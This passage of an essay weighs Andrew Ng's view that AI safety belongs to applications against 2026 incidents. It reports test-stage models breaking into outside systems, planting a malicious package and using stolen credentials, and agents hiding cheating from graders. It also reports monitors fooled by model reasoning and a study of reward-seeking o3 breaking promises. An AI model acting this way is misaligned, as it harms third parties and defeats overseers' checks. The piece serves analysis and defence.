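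In the lab, the agent still has more permissions than it needs. Roberts lets the developers' group create tables and models, and the agent's account inherits both permissions as a member. Developers may need them, but an agent that answers questions about pay probably doesn't. A separate group for agents, with access only to the two functions and whatever those functions require, would follow the course's principle of least privilege more closely.

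Averages can also reveal individual salaries. If a department has one employee, its average salary is that person's salary. Larger departments have a similar problem when somebody leaves. Suppose five people earn an average of $80,000, and after one of them leaves the other four earn an average of $75,000:

$$5 \times 80{,}000 - 4 \times 75{,}000 = 100{,}000$$

Anyone who saw both averages can work out that the person who left earned $100,000, provided the others' pay stayed the same. The functions in *Lab 1* have no minimum group size. A minimum of ten people, for example, would solve the first problem but not the second, which also affects larger groups.

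The other two labs cover building, evaluating and deploying the agent. Learners use MLflow to record versions of the agent and to log its inputs, outputs and decisions. Developers can find wrong answers by evaluating the agent before launch, and can use the logs to trace mistakes afterwards. For example, a bank could find the conversation that led to an improper refund, but it might not be able to recover the money.

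An agent that can make payments also needs limits on how it uses the access it has. This problem doesn't arise in the lab, because the staff agent's two functions only read data. The bookshop's bot had a legitimate reason to issue refunds and would have been much less useful without that permission. A safer design would put the refund rules in the tool's code, which would look up the order and block an ineligible refund regardless of the model's output. Similarly, the bank's account tool could take the customer's identity from the login rather than the conversation, so that a customer who got the chatbot to look up someone else's balance would still see only their own.

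## How the courses fit Andrew Ng's view of AI risk

The four courses teach developers to measure a language model's answers, attack the product built on it, filter its messages and limit what it can access, all without changing the model itself. This fits Andrew Ng's argument, which he has made since 2023, that safety rules and tests should apply to products and their uses, and that much of the alarm about the models themselves is hype.

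### Motors, blenders and bombs

On 6 December 2023, Ng took part in a US Senate forum on AI risk. The *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023) gives his most detailed argument that lawmakers should regulate applications of AI rather than the technology itself. He writes that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, with too many uses to list. He argues that some of those uses do harm, and that a regulator who knows the use can say which outcomes are acceptable. For example, a medical device should be safe, and software that decides on loans should not discriminate.

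Ng compares AI models to electric motors. A 100-horsepower motor suits a car and a 2-horsepower motor suits a blender, but either could power machinery in a bioweapons lab, so horsepower is a poor measure of danger. He objects for the same reason to rules that judge a model by the computation used to train it. He would set stricter requirements for applications with more users, because a chatbot with 100 million users can do more damage than a research project with 100.

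In the statement, Ng also roughly estimates the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within a century. He multiplies three probabilities: that a leading AI system adopts a goal that involves killing everyone (under 0.1%), that other leading systems fail to notice and stop it (under 1%), and that it gets the means to do it (under 1%).

$$0.001 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = \frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000}$$

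He calls the calculation hypothetical and its assumptions debatable. The second assumption is probably the weakest, because it treats other AI systems as reliable safeguards. If similar training gave them the same fault, so that they failed half the time, the estimate would rise fifty-fold, to 1 in 200,000.

Malo Bourgon, chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risk of losing control of AI, told the same forum that coming general AI systems are different and that the old approach will not work for them. This is the main disagreement. An AI agent partly decides for itself how to carry out a task, unlike a motor, which does nothing until somebody uses it.

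Ng tested a version of this worry himself. In a letter the following week, *AI Doomsday Scenarios and How to Guard Against Them* (2023), he describes giving OpenAI's GPT-4 a function that would supposedly start a nuclear war, then telling it to reduce carbon emissions and that humans were their main cause. GPT-4 never called the function, and chose options such as a publicity campaign instead. Ng concluded that the chance of AI wiping people out by accident was "vanishingly small", and that deliberate misuse, especially for bioweapons, deserved more study. The test was small and the function implausible, so it supports a much narrower conclusion. Ng also credits the good behaviour of such models to training on human ratings, which is part of how the model is made rather than how any application is built.

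In *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024), Ng argues that "safety is a property of applications," not of models, and applies this to California's SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety assessments and a way to shut models down. He objects mainly that it could make a model's builder liable when somebody else used the model to cause, say, $500 million in damage. He compares model builders to motor makers, who under such a law would close or make motors too small to be useful. He adds that nobody knows how to build a model that can't be used for harm, since people can remove the safety training from open models and jailbreak closed ones.

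This argument relies heavily on the comparison with motors. Marcus points out in *The misguided backlash against California's SB-1047* that explosives also have good and bad uses, yet nobody is allowed to make them and sell them to just anyone. The two sides disagree about whether AI is more like a motor or an explosive, so neither comparison can settle the dispute.

Kohler and Klaus (2024) report that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 but affirmed his support for its safety objectives. "We won!" Ng wrote in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* (2024). He asked for regulation based on "science, not science-fiction", but also for more research on AI's risks and more transparency about models, with help from red teaming.

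Andrew Ng's *The Difference Between "AI Safety" and "Responsible AI"* (February 2025) recommends the term "responsible AI" on the grounds that AI, like a laptop, is neither safe nor unsafe until someone uses it. Ng grants that an unsafe airplane is unsafe because of how it was built, even with a skilled pilot. He counts an airplane as an application, so he can still hold that its engine is neither safe nor unsafe. However, aviation regulators certify engine designs separately, and an engine that tends to break apart is dangerous in any aircraft.

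Ng had not softened his view by September 2026. *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told Bloomberg TV that warnings of extinction were "much more science fiction than science" and that the industry was stoking them for publicity and to shape regulation. An Anthropic researcher's public resignation had set off the latest wave of warnings, and Constantin's outlet found that those that followed were imitative rather than coordinated. Some companies probably do gain from fear. But Ng has interests too, since the startups that AI Fund backs could face higher costs under the rules he opposes. Neither side's interests are evidence of how large the risk is.

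### The fuller version of the argument

Ng credits Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the newsletter AI Snake Oil, with the idea that safety is a property of applications. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) point out that a model usually lacks the information it would need to tell a harmful request from a harmless one, which is a better reason for the idea than the motor analogy.

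Their clearest example is phishing. A phishing email may only mention an approaching deadline and ask the reader to open a link. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model never sees. To prevent phishing, the model would have to refuse to write ordinary emails, including legitimate marketing. Email scanners and lists of blocked sites work better because they operate where the attack takes place. A bank's chatbot has a similar problem when someone asks how the bank checks payslips, because an honest applicant and a forger could ask in the same words.

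Narayanan and Kapoor limit the argument in ways that Ng's one-line version does not. Their essay is mainly about misuse. They think the reasoning applies less strongly to accidents, prompt injection and reward hacking (when a model gets a high score in training without doing the task as intended). They also make exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. Although Ng cites them against a liability law, they end by saying that developers of AI models ought, morally, to bear some of the costs of harmful uses, that the law has no way to make them do so, and that no amount of "guardrails" will close this gap.

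A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), accepts many of Narayanan and Kapoor's points but rejects the blanket rule. Some protections work best in the model and others in the system around it or in how people deploy it, so the best place for a protection depends on the danger. This seems right, and it is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's own view once their exceptions are included.

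### Where the courses match

In his introductions to the WhyLabs and Guardrails AI courses, Ng doesn't mention regulation, extinction or the difference between technology and applications. Any link between the courses and his wider view is therefore an inference, though the courses closely match that view.

Ng wrote in 2025 that "responsible AI" puts the duty on people who build applications, and each course teaches those people to find and fix failures in their own product. The harms the courses cover, such as an invented interest rate or a leaked phone number or employee salary, are also the kind he wants regulators to concentrate on. No lesson covers whether the underlying model might have been dangerous before the developer got access to it.

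Ng also presents safety work as the way to get a product launched. In the WhyLabs introduction, transcribed in *Quick Guide & Tips*, he says that a team can put together a prototype in days or weeks, and that the slow part is finding out whether it is safe to deploy. In the introduction to *Safe and Reliable AI via Guardrails*, he says that many companies worry about the safety and reliability of LLM systems, and that this is slowing investment. He says guardrails make "a huge difference", and that the course should help learners answer people who raise these worries "in a way that helps reassure them."

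A developer can reasonably reassure a manager about the bank's guardrail after measuring how many invented fees it misses. Taking the course doesn't provide that measurement, and even a guardrail that works well on fees doesn't address worries about what AI companies are training.

A simpler explanation for the match is that most developers pay to use another company's model and can't retrain it, so a practical course for them would probably look much like these whatever Ng thought about extinction. DeepLearning.AI also teaches methods that change the model itself. The postscript to Ng's letter about GPT-4 advertises a new course on training models with human ratings to make them more honest, helpful and harmless. The catalogue still used the label "AI Safety" after Ng had argued against the term.

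### Intrusions from inside the laboratory

In 2026, several AI systems that were still being tested and had no customers yet broke into other organisations' computers. This is the strongest evidence against Ng's division between technology and applications. In his Senate statement, an AI system that a company is still testing in its data centre is technology, "essentially a piece of math", and it becomes an application when engineers build it into software for a particular purpose.

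Anthropic published an assessment of four such cases in September. Its Claude models were taking cybersecurity tests that required finding a secret on a fictional target machine. The models were told there was no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository most people use to install Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a real security company's database.

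Anthropic first disclosed three of the cases in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and described them as closer to operational failures. The models had written that they were in a simulation, and the company took this at face value. It withdrew that interpretation in September, after its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real hardly changed the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the behaviour as biased reasoning combined with recklessness.

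The Batch's *Halloween 2026* (2026) describes a larger case at OpenAI, in which about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during a test in July. About 700 of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of those had already got the right answers by cheating and were trying to find out how the grader worked so that they could hide the cheating. OpenAI attributed the behavior partly to training that had reinforced cheating, tasks that the agents could not finish, and agents adopting goals from one another.

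These agents recognised the intrusion as unethical and carried on. In 2023 Ng took comfort in models being smart enough to know that they should obey the law, but such knowledge turned out to offer less protection than it seemed to. The agents also helped one another, which weakens an estimate that relies on AI systems to stop a rogue one.

None of this makes extinction likely. In its four cases, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination and no attempt to evade oversight. Ng could be right about extinction but wrong that safety questions begin with the application. The incidents are hard to dismiss as publicity, because Google and Meta also reported intrusions by their models, and Hugging Face analysed the attack on its own systems.

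### How far better engineering goes

The Halloween issue opens with a letter from Ng, who writes that AI's power creates "real problems to solve" but that people have long used fear to get publicity or sway investors and politicians. The article on escaped agents, which is unsigned and may not be in Ng's words, recommends "better software engineering and safety practices" rather than a pause in development. It recommends that laboratories isolate their tests, give agents short-lived credentials with narrow access, and watch for suspicious activity across systems. The Databricks course also teaches narrow access, by limiting an agent to two functions.

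There is a good case for this answer, because the incidents involved failures in the systems around the models. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. By OpenAI's own account, reported in The Batch, monitors that read its models' written reasoning would have given over a day's warning of the attack on Hugging Face, but the company had left them off for those tests.

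A defender of Ng could argue that an agent with instructions, tools and a target is already an application, with the laboratory as its developer and only user. This would preserve the principle that safety is a property of applications. But rules for applications would then cover tests inside the laboratory before release, which looks a lot like the safety assessments Ng opposed in California.

Better engineering doesn't explain why some models behaved so much worse than others. Anthropic built a simulated version of the kind of test that had gone wrong and ran several models through it:

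| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% |

The scenario was the same, so most of the difference presumably comes from the models. The exact rates are less informative, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and the models that thought they were in a simulation were correct.

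Isolation also doesn't work when an agent needs access to do its job. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after testers had deliberately given it access. Similarly, a bank that uses an agent to pay refunds can limit the agent's permission to make payments but can't remove it.

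Runtime checks help, though unevenly. Anthropic tested the classifier that approves or blocks actions in its coding product on three of the incidents. It would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 7% of an unreleased research model's, though Mythos 5 often tried something similar afterwards. A separate LLM monitor, which reviewed the incidents afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's written reasoning that everything was simulated. Without that reasoning, it flagged about half. But the monitor caught the research model's attack only when the model wrote about the harm it had caused, so hiding the reasoning won't always work. Developers who use an LLM judge on an agent should probably run it both with and without the agent's reasoning.

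The Batch says that agents "must be trained to stop" when they can't complete a task within the rules, which is a measure taken at the level of the model. Anthropic made two versions of Mythos 5 and trained one of them this way, using impossible tasks where only accepting failure earned a reward. Employees found the other version much more usable, so Anthropic released that one, a choice it now considers a mistake. A company building on Mythos 5 had no part in that decision and no practical way to discover it by testing its own chatbot.

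### What an application developer can't see

Training can also produce a model that behaves well for a bad reason. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do the task well or to work out what the grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call the second tendency reward-seeking. The two kinds of model act alike as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

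To tell them apart, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what a model believed about its grader. They took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from one training run and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on thousands of invented news articles, memos and other documents describing a grader that rewarded finishing the task at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty. They trained the other on documents with the roles reversed. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that they needed to finish a coding task.

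| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader wanted completion | Broke the promise when the grader wanted honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended mostly on what it thought the grader would reward. The researchers got a similar result with a test about falsifying reports. They also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. The grader's preference again became more influential during training, while the outcomes of conflicts between other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed much less. This makes it less likely that later versions had simply become better at learning from documents.

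The evidence comes from a single training run, and the researchers used versions without safety training, so the percentages don't describe the o3 that customers could use. The invented documents may also have changed the models in ways that nobody checked. Still, the method worked on models whose loyalties the researchers knew. When they applied it to an open model that another group had trained to cheat on coding tests, the model shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

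Suppose the bank's agent runs on a reward-seeking model and correctly handles all 50 test requests for refunds. The earlier calculation, which put the failure rate at no more than 5.8%, relies on the tests resembling real use. They might not, even if the bank copied the requests word for word from real customers, because the model might behave differently when it picks up signs that it is being graded.

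The bank couldn't easily run the experiment itself, because it can't retrain the saved versions of a model that it rents. Fixing the model's behaviour is even harder. Højmark and colleagues warn that punishing bad behaviour may teach a reward-seeking model only which behaviour gets checked. They also count a monitor in a finished product as a grader, so the model might try to satisfy a guardrail too. Its answers might then quote the bank's documents closely enough to pass the check without helping the customer much. That last step is an inference, since the study didn't test chatbots with guardrails.

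A refund tool that does its own check of the order would still stop a reward-seeking agent from paying an ineligible customer. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) recommends looking for the reward-seeking tendency during training as well as after deployment. Only the company that trains the model, or someone it gives access to, can look during training.
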